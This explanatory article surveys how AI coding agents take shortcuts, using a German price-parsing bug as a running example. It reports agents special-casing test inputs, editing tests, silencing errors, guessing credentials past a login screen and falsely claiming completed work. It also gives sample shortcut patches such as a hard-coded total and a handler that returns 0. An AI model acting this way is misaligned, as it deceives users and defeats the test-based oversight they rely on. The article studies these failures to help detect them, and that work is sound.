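# Shortcuts and unfixed bugs in the work of AI coding agents

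## What coding agents do and what counts as a shortcut

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to carry out a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent works on the project's files until it reports that the job is finished. Usually a test or other automatic check supports that report. But an agent can get a check to pass without doing the job, for instance by writing the expected answer into the program or by patching only the place where a fault shows. Such changes are shortcuts, and they get past oversight that relies on automatic checks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight is coming to rely on automated tests because agents now write more code than any developer can review.

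### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and standing instructions. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent typically responds to "fix the failing tests" by running the tests, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again.

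The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool request. Bolin gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as an example of such a message. Nothing in the basic loop compares the message with the files on disk, so the turn would end the same way if the file did not exist.

The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, the settings and the system prompt (the maker's standing instructions), and it controls what text reaches the model. That text has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take in and produce in a single call. The conversation, the contents of files and the output of commands all take up space in the window. When the window is nearly full, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may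 disappear when this happens.

Developers put a project's lasting rules in an instruction file, which the agent receives in each session. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Many other agents use AGENTS.md, an open format that more than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted. These files typically contain the project's build and test commands and its style conventions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these rules as "context, not enforced configuration". The model takes them into account but may still fail to follow them.

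A test is code that runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected value. A linter scans source code for suspicious or untidy patterns without running it. A type checker looks for places where the code supplies one kind of value, such as text, but needs another, such as a number. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends giving the agent a check of this sort, because "Claude stops when the work looks done" and a pass or fail is a better signal. Developers can also install a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn and can make it continue until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks the agent from stopping eight times in a row. The advice is sound, but an agent that works until a test passes can stop at the first edit that makes it pass, even if that edit doesn't fix the bug.

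### A misread price

Consider a small online shop whose program contains this function:

```python
# prices.py
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The function `parse_price` turns a written price into a number. It deletes commas, which separate thousands in English. In German, a dot separates thousands and a comma marks the decimals, so "1.299,00" becomes "1.29900", and an item that costs 1,299 euros enters the program at about 1.30. The invoice, refund and report parts of the program all call `parse_price`. A test builds an order of two of these items, compares the total with 2,598.00, and fails.

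The user tells the agent that German prices come out wrong, points to the failing order test and asks for a fix. The project's instruction file has a rule that locale codes belong in the configuration. A locale code is a short label that selects a country's formats. The shop's configuration already has the code for German as used in Germany, `LOCALE = "de_DE"`. A second test, which covers the tax calculation and is unrelated to the parser, was failing before the agent began.

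### Three conditions

A change to a program is a shortcut if it passes the visible check but leaves part of the request undone, and the agent could have written a fuller solution.

The visible check is usually a test, though it may be no more than a program that starts without an error message. Work that a check does not cover is harder to see, and Zhao and colleagues devised a way to measure it. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agents could run the visible tests, which try every feature singly. The researchers kept back a set of held-out tests, which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests try joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification already demands the combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets. The measure is a subtraction:

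gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and gaps remained.

Zhao and colleagues call this figure the reward hacking gap. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives hard-coded answers and altered tests as standard examples from coding. But the gap measures undone work whatever its cause. One agent in the SpecBench experiments produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs, which a misunderstanding of the task would not explain. In other programs, features worked individually but failed to share data with each other, which may have been the best the agent could do. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which is consistent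 with inability causing part of the gap.

This is why the definition needs the condition about ability. The most direct evidence that an agent could have done better is that it did better on the same kind of task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted an optional shortcut in each of three machine-learning tasks. Two of the tasks also contained a real pattern that an honest solution could use, while the third had none and the right response was to report that. According to two judging models, seven agents exploited the shortcut in about 57% of runs. The same agent sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes left it alone on tasks with identical structure. For six of the seven agents, the transcripts of most runs in which they cheated also showed awareness of the problem. The rates do not carry over to bug fixing today, because the tasks were data modelling exercises and newer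 releases have since replaced the models tested. The method does carry over, since an evaluator can run an agent again and see whether it finds the fuller solution.

An honest mistake can look like a shortcut from the outside. Suppose the agent searches the shop's code, never finds the line that deletes the commas, and corrects the invoice total because it believes the fault is there. The test passes and refunds stay wrong, but the agent did what it could with what it had found. If its log shows that it read `parse_price`, identified the comma as the cause and then edited the invoice total anyway, a fuller solution was available and the edit is a shortcut. Many cases will fall between these two, and nobody can classify them without the log.

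Researchers define shortcuts differently. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a method for detecting shortcuts while a model writes code, uses a general solution that passes hidden tests as its standard, but it records every attempted shortcut, including failed attempts and 150 runs in which the final code also passed the hidden tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts forbidden acts, so an agent that edits the tests has hacked even if its program is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) considers how the agent arrived at a patch, so copying the fix from the project's original pull request (the record of a proposed change) counts against the agent even if the patch works. None of these correct programs would be a shortcut under the three conditions, because they leave nothing in the request undone. Rates from these studies are therefore not interchangeable,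 and a study that counts acts can report more cases of hacking than there are broken programs.

Unfinished work may also be what the user wanted. In a 1992 report quoted in Cutter Consortium's *Ward Cunningham*, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hurried code to financial debt, saying that a little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Fowler's *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009) separates deliberate debt, which a team knowingly takes on, from inadvertent debt, which it discovers later. If the shop's owner had asked for correct invoices by tonight and a proper parser next week, a patch to the invoices alone would be deliberate debt, and the agent would have done everything the owner asked for tonight. The same patch in answer to the actual request leaves the owner with a debt that nobody mentioned. A closing message that discloses the debt lets the owner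 accept or refuse it.

People often call an agent that takes shortcuts lazy. The word means that the agent did less work than the request needed, and it implies no motive. A human programmer may take a shortcut out of boredom or fatigue, but a shortcut in an agent's code is not evidence that the model has anything comparable.

### Five responses to the same request

The crudest response writes the expected total into the program:

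```python
# invoices.py
def order_total(order):
    if order.id == "A-1042":
        return 2598.00
    return sum(parse_price(i.price) * i.quantity for i in order.items)
```

The order test passes, but every other German order is still wrong, and so are all refunds and reports. Even order A-1042 will be wrong if the customer adds a third item, because its total no longer depends on its contents. This is special-casing, where the code recognises a particular test input and returns the answer without computing it. The test was written before the fix, and the agent could not edit it. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* calls such a test "proof the bug is gone", but this case is a counterexample.

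An agent can instead do a real calculation in the wrong place:

```python
# invoices.py
def item_price(item):
    if config.LOCALE == "de_DE":
        return float(item.price.replace(".", "").replace(",", "."))
    return parse_price(item.price)
```

German invoices are now correct for any order. Refunds and reports still call the faulty function, so a customer who returns the 1,299-euro item gets back about 1.30 euros. The code also breaks the rule in the instruction file because the invoice code now contains "de_DE" as a magic string, a literal value with a special meaning that should be defined in one named place. Babel's *Numbers and Currencies* shows that Colombia uses the same separators as Germany, so if the shop opens a branch there, its invoices will be wrong too.

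The original function raises no error on "1.299,00". It returns a wrong number. An agent might make the function stricter, so that it rejects text it cannot convert, and then catch the resulting error:

```python
# prices.py
def parse_price(text):
    try:
        return float(text)
    except ValueError:
        return 0
```

The order test still fails, because the total is now 0. This version passes only a weaker check, that the program runs to the end without an error message, so it is a shortcut only where nobody checks more than that. All three callers now produce worse results. The shop bills nothing, refunds nothing and reports no revenue for the item, and even the English price "1,299.00", which the old function handled correctly, becomes 0. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, found that agents prioritized runnable code over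 correct code and repeatedly suppressed errors that the user needed to see.

A repair of the parser is no longer than these:

```python
# prices.py
import config
from babel.numbers import parse_decimal

def parse_price(text):
    return float(parse_decimal(text, locale=config.LOCALE))
```

Babel is a Python library for national formats. Its `parse_decimal` function turns the German "1.099,98" into 1099.98 and raises an error on text it cannot parse. Invoices, refunds and reports all use the right number, the order test passes, and the locale code stays in the configuration. This completes the request, but the tax test still fails. A closing message that mentioned only the parser would leave the user to find that out later, and a message that all tests pass would be false.

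The fifth response makes the same change to the code and differs in its closing message:

```text
parse_price now follows config.LOCALE, and the order test passes.
The tax test still fails. It failed before my first edit,
and I have not changed anything in the tax code.
```

To write this truthfully, the agent has to run the tests once before it edits anything. The tax calculation is still broken, but the user knows about it and can ask for a second fix. Some maintainers would want the agent to go on and fix it without asking. For example, the sample file on the AGENTS.md site includes an instruction to fix errors until "the whole suite is green". The shop's instruction file has no such rule, so it is unclear how much the agent should change.

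## Hard-coded values: inline constants and answers written for the tests

Two of the patches to the shop hard-code a value by writing it directly into the program, but they have different faults. One hard-codes the locale code `"de_DE"`. It calculates the right total for any German invoice, including invoices that no test covers, but the locale code belongs in the configuration, and keeping it in the program makes later changes to the shop riskier. The other patch hard-codes the invoice total for order A-1042, `2598.00`. It calculates nothing for that order, so the total becomes wrong as soon as the customer adds a third item.

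### Where the line falls

An inlined value usually causes trouble later, when someone changes the program. Suppose another session repairs the refunds in the same style as the invoices, but writes the locale code with a hyphen, as many web standards do:

```python
# invoices.py
if config.LOCALE == "de_DE":

# refunds.py
if config.LOCALE == "de-DE":
```

The condition in `refunds.py` is never true, so refunds stay wrong. Python raises no error because comparing two different strings is legal. If both files used a constant from the configuration, such as `config.GERMAN`, a misspelt name would stop the program with an error that points to the line.

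How much this matters depends on the project. In a ten-line script whose owner has no rule about locale codes, the same text would be a matter of taste.

Special-casing is a more serious fault, but it can be hard to tell from good code. A table of stored answers is often the right design. A calendar program can store the number of days in each month because twelve entries and a rule for leap years cover every case. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, cannot work this way because the number of programs people might give it is unlimited. A reviewer therefore needs to check whether the table covers every input that the request covers, or only the inputs in the tests.

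Default values raise a similar problem. Suppose the shop's owner asks for shipping costs that depend on weight, and the only test checks that a one-kilogram parcel costs 4.95 euros to ship. The owner may well want a function that defaults to 4.95 when the weight is missing, but a function that charges 4.95 for every parcel passes the same test while ignoring the weight.

Whether a placeholder is a shortcut depends on whether the agent could have found the real value. An agent that connects an online shop to a payment service may need a secret key that only the owner has. Writing `PAYMENT_KEY = "REPLACE_ME"` and mentioning it in the closing message is not a shortcut, because the agent had no way to get the key. If the key was already in the project's settings and the agent didn't look, the work is incomplete, though the owner at least knows from the message what to fix. Inventing a key in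 the right format would be worst, because it wouldn't look unfinished.

### Hard-coded values in real projects

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, studied problems that developers blamed on AI. They searched public GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and inspected all 914 matches by hand. Only 230 were real cases. Most of the others were false matches, and the rest were duplicates or no longer accessible. They also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model had apologised or admitted a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. They built a taxonomy of 87 types of issue from all three sources.

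One type is the "hard-coded invalid value / placeholder", which the researchers found in nine commits, five exchanges in the conversations and one interview. It was much less common than missed edge cases, which had 44 instances, but none of the earlier taxonomies they compared included it.

In Tufano and colleagues' main example, Copilot moved a project from version 3.5.1 of the OpenSSL encryption library to version 3.5.2 and also changed the checksum, a short text calculated from a file that lets a script confirm it has downloaded the right one. The new checksum was invalid, so the script would have downloaded the correct version and then rejected it. The fault was a false value rather than a magic string, since the checksum already had a named constant. It was not special-casing either, because any test that ran the download would have failed. Tufano and colleagues found that such false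 values are often texts that the model cannot work out from the surrounding code. They advise developers to supply these texts in the prompt where possible and to check them afterwards.

The taxonomy lists magic numbers separately, as a maintainability problem. None of its 87 types describes code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Special-casing may still occur in real projects, because a developer has to notice a fault before describing it in a commit message, and special-cased code passes the tests that would normally reveal the fault. Many of the conversations also took place in a chat window, where ChatGPT was not working through a test suite.

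The nearest case in the study is a program for reading shop receipts. Whenever the developer showed ChatGPT a receipt line the program could not read, the model adjusted the search pattern to fit that line, and some of these adjustments later caused crashes. It never designed a parser that could handle the variety of real receipts. The program did process its input, so this is not strictly special-casing, but like special-cased code, it worked mainly on the examples the model had already seen.

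These counts can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many AI-written commits contained a hard-coded value that the developer corrected without comment or never corrected. The conversations all come from ChatGPT, and the commits stop in October 2025, before the current models were released.

Automated scans cover far more code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counts code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, in commits written with AI assistants. Unused arguments alone account for 24,357 smells. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examines 945 build files, which control how a program is assembled, before and after agents changed them. The changes introduced 364 smells in 66 of the files, while 824 files had none before or after. Both papers' smell totals combine many kinds of fault, so neither gives a rate for hard-coded values. Magic strings are also hard for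 scanners to find. A scanner can flag a bare number in a calculation, but flagging `"de_DE"` requires knowing that the project keeps locale codes in its configuration.

### Answers that fit only the visible tests

Special-casing is easier to measure, because new inputs expose it. SpecBench, introduced in the previous section, supplies such inputs in its held-out tests. The agent starts with a specification and starter code with empty functions, then revises its program many times. A separate search program chooses which versions to develop further, and most of the search methods favour versions that score well on the visible tests. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both the visible and held-out tests, which proves that a complete solution exists.

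Zhao and colleagues describe four programs that show what the subtraction can and cannot reveal:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from a lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database whose features do not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

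The lookup table is the 2,900-line "compiler" already mentioned. Codex obtained the correct outputs for the visible test programs from an existing compiler and stored them. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which was much better on programs outside those tests. The search program selected the lookup table because it scored 97% on the visible tests, while the genuine compiler scored 53%. A developer who accepts whichever version passes the most tests would make the same choice.

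The database has a large gap for a different reason. It can join tables and group rows, but the grouping code can't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a deliberate exploit. When they sorted the generated programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that failed to combine or missed edge cases were much more common. So the gap greatly overstates how often agents write answers for the tests.

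The supervised compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with continuous human oversight, supports this reading. It passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. Almost all of its gap came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The suite it was developed against contained only valid programs, so the gap came from an untested part of the C language rather than from memorised answers.

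The gap can also make a run look better than it was. Some runs on the compiler task had a gap of zero because the compiler did not work at all and failed both sets of tests equally. Interpreting the gap therefore also requires the held-out score.

The worst gaps were larger on larger tasks. Among tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100. A line fitted to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. But the fit was loose, and size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

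Even a strong model could leave a large gap. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tested. Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The newer models would probably have smaller gaps on the same tasks, because gaps tended to shrink as models got stronger.

Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about nine points. More thorough visible tests seem to help when the agent can write the missing code and only needs a test to show that it is missing.

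### Tests that contradict the request

A failed held-out test shows that work is missing, but not whether the agent tried to do it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that ambiguity by altering tests so that no honest solution can pass. In the shop example, this would mean changing the expected total from 2,598.00 to 2,599.00. Two items at 1,299 euros cost 2,598, so a correct parser fails the test. The agent should leave the correct parser alone and report that the test is wrong.

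The researchers altered tasks from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The researchers told agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it. Agents could read and edit the tests, though they were told not to edit them. They could submit up to ten times. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks an agent passed.

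Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, and an agent can pass by special-casing that input to return the wrong value. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different result from the same input. A function that always returns the same answer for the same input cannot pass both tests, so an agent has to interfere with the tests or do something more elaborate.

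GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. The study tested models from 2025, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between them is still useful because it shows that the same model can look almost entirely honest or mostly dishonest depending on the task. Bug reports from real projects are longer and vaguer than programming puzzles, and the agents also had more tools on the SWE-bench tasks, so it is hard to say which of these caused the gap.

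For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues kept only the altered tests that the project's original fix failed. This shows that each test disagrees with the original fix, but not that the bug report rules out the altered value. Where a report leaves a detail open, an agent might reasonably treat the test as the more precise statement of what the user wants. The instruction to report contradictions weakens this excuse, but some of the passes counted in the 76% may be misreadings.

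The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers replaced their loosest prompt with their strictest. The loosest prompt told the agent to "pass all tests", which was impossible, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than 85% of tasks when the researchers removed those words. The large drop came from the strict prompt, which told the agent to stop and explain. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

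Letting the agent end a task by flagging it for a human worked better on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This suggests that part of the cheating happened because the agent had to keep submitting code until something passed.

The cheating rate includes other methods besides special-casing. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the altered input, while Anthropic's models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Making the tests read-only prevents edits but not special-casing. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but it also led to fewer correct solutions on the original tasks.

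The more capable models in the study generally cheated more, whereas on SpecBench stronger models had smaller gaps. These findings are compatible. A weak model may fail an impossible test because it cannot find a way around it, which counts as not cheating. On SpecBench, weaker models write incomplete programs, which widen the gap. Capability alone did not determine the cheating rate, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

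### Later models

Anthropic has used impossible coding problems in its own evaluations. The results for two models released in 2026 appear in *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings:

| Model | No added prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate by almost half and Opus 4.6's by a sixth. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts in each condition. If so, the results with and without the prompt differ by seven attempts for Mythos Preview and three for Opus 4.6, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. The prompt also may not always help. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

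Anthropic's published figures for newer models measure a different kind of cheating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports how often the model cheated successfully while training on coding tasks. The rate was about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. This figure counts attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the material that the task provides, so it would not include an agent that copies `2598.00` from a visible test. It also counts only attempts that earned a reward. On the coding tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, a judging model flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

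The same document describes a different kind of impossible task, in which Anthropic gave its models jobs to do on a computer but put a login screen in the way and supplied no password. Every production Claude model in the comparison, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess or find credentials in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the restriction. This was not a programming task, and Anthropic had discovered that some of its training tasks rewarded guessing, which may have made the behaviour unusually common. Still, Mythos 5.1 cheated very often when it had no legitimate way to finish, even though its cheating rate in training was very low. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated behavioural audit.

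There is less evidence about OpenAI's newest models. The OpenAI results in ImpossibleBench and SpecBench come from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which are several releases old, so their rates should not be used as estimates for current models.

### Whether impossible tasks predict ordinary behaviour

On an ordinary task the agent can pass honestly, so a 20% cheating rate on impossible tasks does not mean that 20% of everyday fixes are fake. If an agent tries an honest solution first and considers cheating only after it gets stuck, the rates are related like this:

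share of tasks with cheating = (share on which the honest attempt fails) × (share of those on which the agent then cheats)

As a hypothetical example, an agent that gets stuck on 5% of its tasks and cheats on 20% of those would cheat on 1% of all its tasks. A more capable agent gets stuck less often, so its overall cheating rate could fall even if it cheated just as often on impossible tasks.

Some evidence supports the assumption that agents try honestly first. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The study concerns looking up an existing fix rather than hard-coding, but the agent faces a similar choice between working out an answer and obtaining one. Gui had blocked the network and removed later versions of the code, so there was no fix to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, typically after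 its own attempt had stalled. Models rarely looked for a fix on easy tasks, and none did when the task was to correct an email address in a file header.

Gui also found large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, met the criteria on only one task, and Gui considers its actions there ordinary engineering. Depending on the context, looking through installed software can be a search for the answer or a normal step in fixing a build. The study included no OpenAI models.

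But agents sometimes take shortcuts even when they aren't stuck. In the BAITBENCH experiments described earlier, they often took an optional shortcut when the data also supported an honest solution. The formula leaves out such cases, so its estimate will be too low for some agents.

Contradictory tests also occur outside benchmarks. Most of the testing problems that Tufano and colleagues found in commits and conversations were AI-written tests with incorrect expectations. If one agent writes a wrong test and another has to make it pass, the second agent has been given an impossible task by accident.

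Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a multiple-choice accounting question found in the company's monitoring of its own use of Claude. The model correctly subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 and got 3,300, which was not one of the options. It then guessed that the answer key would contain 3,600 and presented that number as the result of the calculation. Anthropic found misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

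Impossible tasks are therefore best treated as a measure of what an agent does when it cannot pass the tests honestly. To estimate how often it cheats in ordinary work, an evaluator would also need to know how often it meets that situation and how often it cheats on tasks it could have solved. SpecBench's method can help with the latter, because held-out tests can expose special-casing on those tasks. Someone would still have to read the code that fails the held-out tests to tell memorised answers from honest bugs.

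## Problems hidden instead of solved: silenced errors and incomplete reports

Suppression means removing the sign of a problem while the problem remains. Coding agents do this both in code and in their closing messages. In code, an agent can stop an error or warning from appearing, so that the program seems to work, as with the patch that made `parse_price` return 0 for any text it could not convert. In the closing message, an agent can leave out a failure or describe unchecked work as tested, so that the user believes the job is finished. An example would be a message that all tests pass, sent while the tax test is failing.

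A problem is hardest to notice when an agent both silences the error and omits it from its report. If the agent disables a failing test but says so, the user can turn the test back on. If it leaves the test on but reports that everything passes, the user will find the failure on the next test run. If it disables the test and also reports success, neither the test results nor the report shows the failure.

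### How code hides a failure

When an operation fails, Python raises an exception. Unless some other code catches the exception, the program stops and prints the line where the failure happened. Programmers call the code that catches it a handler. Handlers are one common way to suppress a problem, and default values, disabled checks and altered tests are others:

| Form | Example | What it hides |
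|---|---|---|
| Catch-all handler | `except Exception: pass` | Almost any error in the block, even a misspelt variable name |
| Invented fallback value | `rate = rates.get(currency, 1.0)` | The shop has no exchange rate for this currency |
| Disabled type check | `find_order(id).total  # type: ignore` | The order may not exist |
| Skipped test | `@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")` | Whatever the test would have caught |
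| Weakened test | `assert total > 0`, where the test used to require 2598.00 | Any wrong total above zero |

With the fallback rate of 1.0, an order for 10,000 yen is recorded as 10,000 euros. The weakened test would have passed despite the shop's original bug, because two items misread as 1.299 euros each add up to about 2.60. A skipped test is easier to spot because the testing tool pytest counts it separately in its summary, but the run still succeeds, so an automatic check that looks only for success will let it through. Many Python linters also let a `# noqa` comment silence their warnings about a line.

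Each of these lines is appropriate in some cases. A rate of 1.0 is correct for an order in euros, and a team may reasonably skip a test that depends on a server under repair. The lines become suppression when the problem is still there and someone who needs to know about it can no longer find out.

### Why a wrong number costs more than a crash

Suppose a German customer tries to buy the item that costs 1,299 euros, and `parse_price` cannot read the price. If the function raises an exception, the order fails immediately. The shop may lose the sale, but the error log records the line that failed, so whoever maintains the shop can start fixing the parser that day.

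If the function returns 0 instead, the shop ships the item with an invoice for 0 euros. It loses 1,299 euros on every such order until someone notices. Since no code reports an error, they may not notice until quarterly revenue comes in low, and they then have to trace the problem from the revenue report through the invoices to the parser.

Fixing the parser corrects future orders, but the zeros already stored remain. If the shop stores only the converted number, a failed conversion looks the same as a free sample whose price really is 0, so someone has to find the original text of every old price.

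A zero on an invoice is at least easy to notice. The shop's original bug turned 1,299 euros into about 1.30, which looks like an ordinary price for a small item. Invented fallback values hide faults in the same way, and the more plausible the value, the longer the fault is likely to go unfixed.

### When hiding an error is right

Crashing is not always better. Suppose the shop imports 10,000 prices from a supplier every night, and the supplier sometimes writes "Preis auf Anfrage" (price on request) where the number should be. If the import stops at the first such row, the shop opens in the morning with yesterday's prices. The shop's owner knows that these rows will turn up, so the program can skip them and keep a record:

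```python
# supplier_import.py
import logging
from babel.numbers import NumberFormatError
from prices import parse_price

def import_prices(rows):
    prices, rejected = {}, []
    for row in rows:
        try:
            prices[row.item] = parse_price(row.price)
        except NumberFormatError:
            logging.warning("Cannot read price %r for %s", row.price, row.item)
            rejected.append(row)
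    return prices, rejected
```

This handler catches only the exception that Babel raises for unreadable numbers, so a misspelt variable name would still stop the import. It logs and returns the rejected rows instead of making up prices for them, so the rest of the program can show those rows to someone. But if the supplier changes its format and all 10,000 rows fail, the import ends normally with an empty price list. A more careful version would stop once more than a small share of the rows had failed.

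*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that saves data. When the save fails, the error handler writes a warning to the log and then returns "ok", the same status the function returns after a successful save. Any program that calls the function will carry on as if the data were safe. Parris's standard is that a program's visible output should accurately show whether it succeeded, and a warning in a log that the calling program never reads does not meet it.

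Disabling a check can also be legitimate, since linters and type checkers raise false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles warnings about Java programs from the analysis tool SonarQube. One part of the system classifies each warning, and another part then fixes or suppresses it accordingly. Classifying first is useful because the system decides whether a warning deserves a fix before it finds out how hard the fix is. An agent that decided afterwards could fail to repair the code and then conclude that the warning was false.

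The way an agent suppresses a warning also affects what else is hidden. In Java, a `//NOSONAR` comment silences every SonarQube warning on one line. A `@SuppressWarnings` annotation silences a single rule, but across a whole method or class, including code added later. CodeCureAgent prompts its model to prefer the comment because the annotation can hide more than intended.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) applies a similar approach to old JavaScript projects. Its agents add type information so that the checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, can examine the code. After each edit, a script compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference. When an agent cannot clear an error without changing what the program does, it inserts a `@ts-expect-error` comment, which silences errors on the following line. If the error points to a real bug, the comment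 marks it for human review. If the code is valid but hard to describe in types, the comment explains why. Once someone repairs the line, the checker reports that the comment is no longer needed. The bugs stay in the program for now, but developers can find them by searching for the comments.

Both systems follow their designers' procedure for handling warnings. They show that agents can suppress warnings responsibly, but not how often an ordinary agent silences a check without being asked.

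### How often agents silence errors

Columbia DAPLab documented every failure it met while building its applications, from small display bugs to crashes, and sorted the hundreds of cases into nine patterns: error-handling problems, misplaced interface elements, inconsistent program state, broken business rules, database errors, faulty connections to outside services, security holes, repeated code, and losing track of the project as it grows. Its three main findings concern error handling, business rules, and the difficulty of larger projects.

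Two of its examples come from a journal application with a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. In one, the summary fails and the code writes the error to the browser's developer console, where the people who use these tools would rarely look, while the screen keeps showing "Generating…". In the other, the agent uses a placeholder key for the summary service without asking for a real one. The call fails, and the application displays a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day…" as though it were the summary. The second failure is harder to notice, because a user who wrote about a pleasant day may never realise that the sentence has nothing to do with the entry, whereas a user watching a stuck screen will eventually suspect a fault.

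The group tested the tools in November 2025, when two of the five ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. Its published table shows which patterns appeared in which tools, but not how many failures each tool had. The group also did not compare the tools with human programmers, who write handlers that swallow errors too.

Parris tried to compare code attributed to AI with code attributed to humans using AIRA, a set of 15 checks for ways a program can conceal a failure. A scanner can run 13 of them automatically. In the largest study, which had 955 files in each group, the AI files had 0.435 high-severity findings per file and the human files had 0.242, a ratio of about 1.8. The AI files had the higher rate in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. An earlier pilot with 300 files in each group found a smaller ratio overall, 1.32, but a larger one in JavaScript, 3.18.

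Factors other than authorship may contribute to the difference. In the pilot, the human files came from repositories with no commits since January 2022, so they were also older than the AI files. They came from only 21 repositories, compared with 126 for the AI files, though the larger study drew its human files from 279. The pilot's AI files came from merged pull requests by agents, which may have written only a few lines of some files. The scanner also can't determine whether a handler suits its purpose, and Parris acknowledges that some flagged behaviour is intentional.

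When Parris had a language model look for the same faults, the scanner produced 44 findings for every one from the model. Parris concludes that models overlook the same kind of failure that they write. But many of the scanner's findings may look harmless to a reader who understands the surrounding code, and checking a sample by hand would help to show which explanation is right. The study supports Columbia's observation that agents tend to silence errors, but Parris also built the scanner, and the figure of 1.8 should be treated with caution until someone else reproduces it.

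### Claims of finished work

Agents can also leave failures out of their reports to users. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex would sometimes falsely claim to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who had asked Claude Code to check 80 files one by one, report any problems and fix those it could. Claude Code replied that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 of them. The anecdote is second-hand, with no log and no indication of which model was running, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

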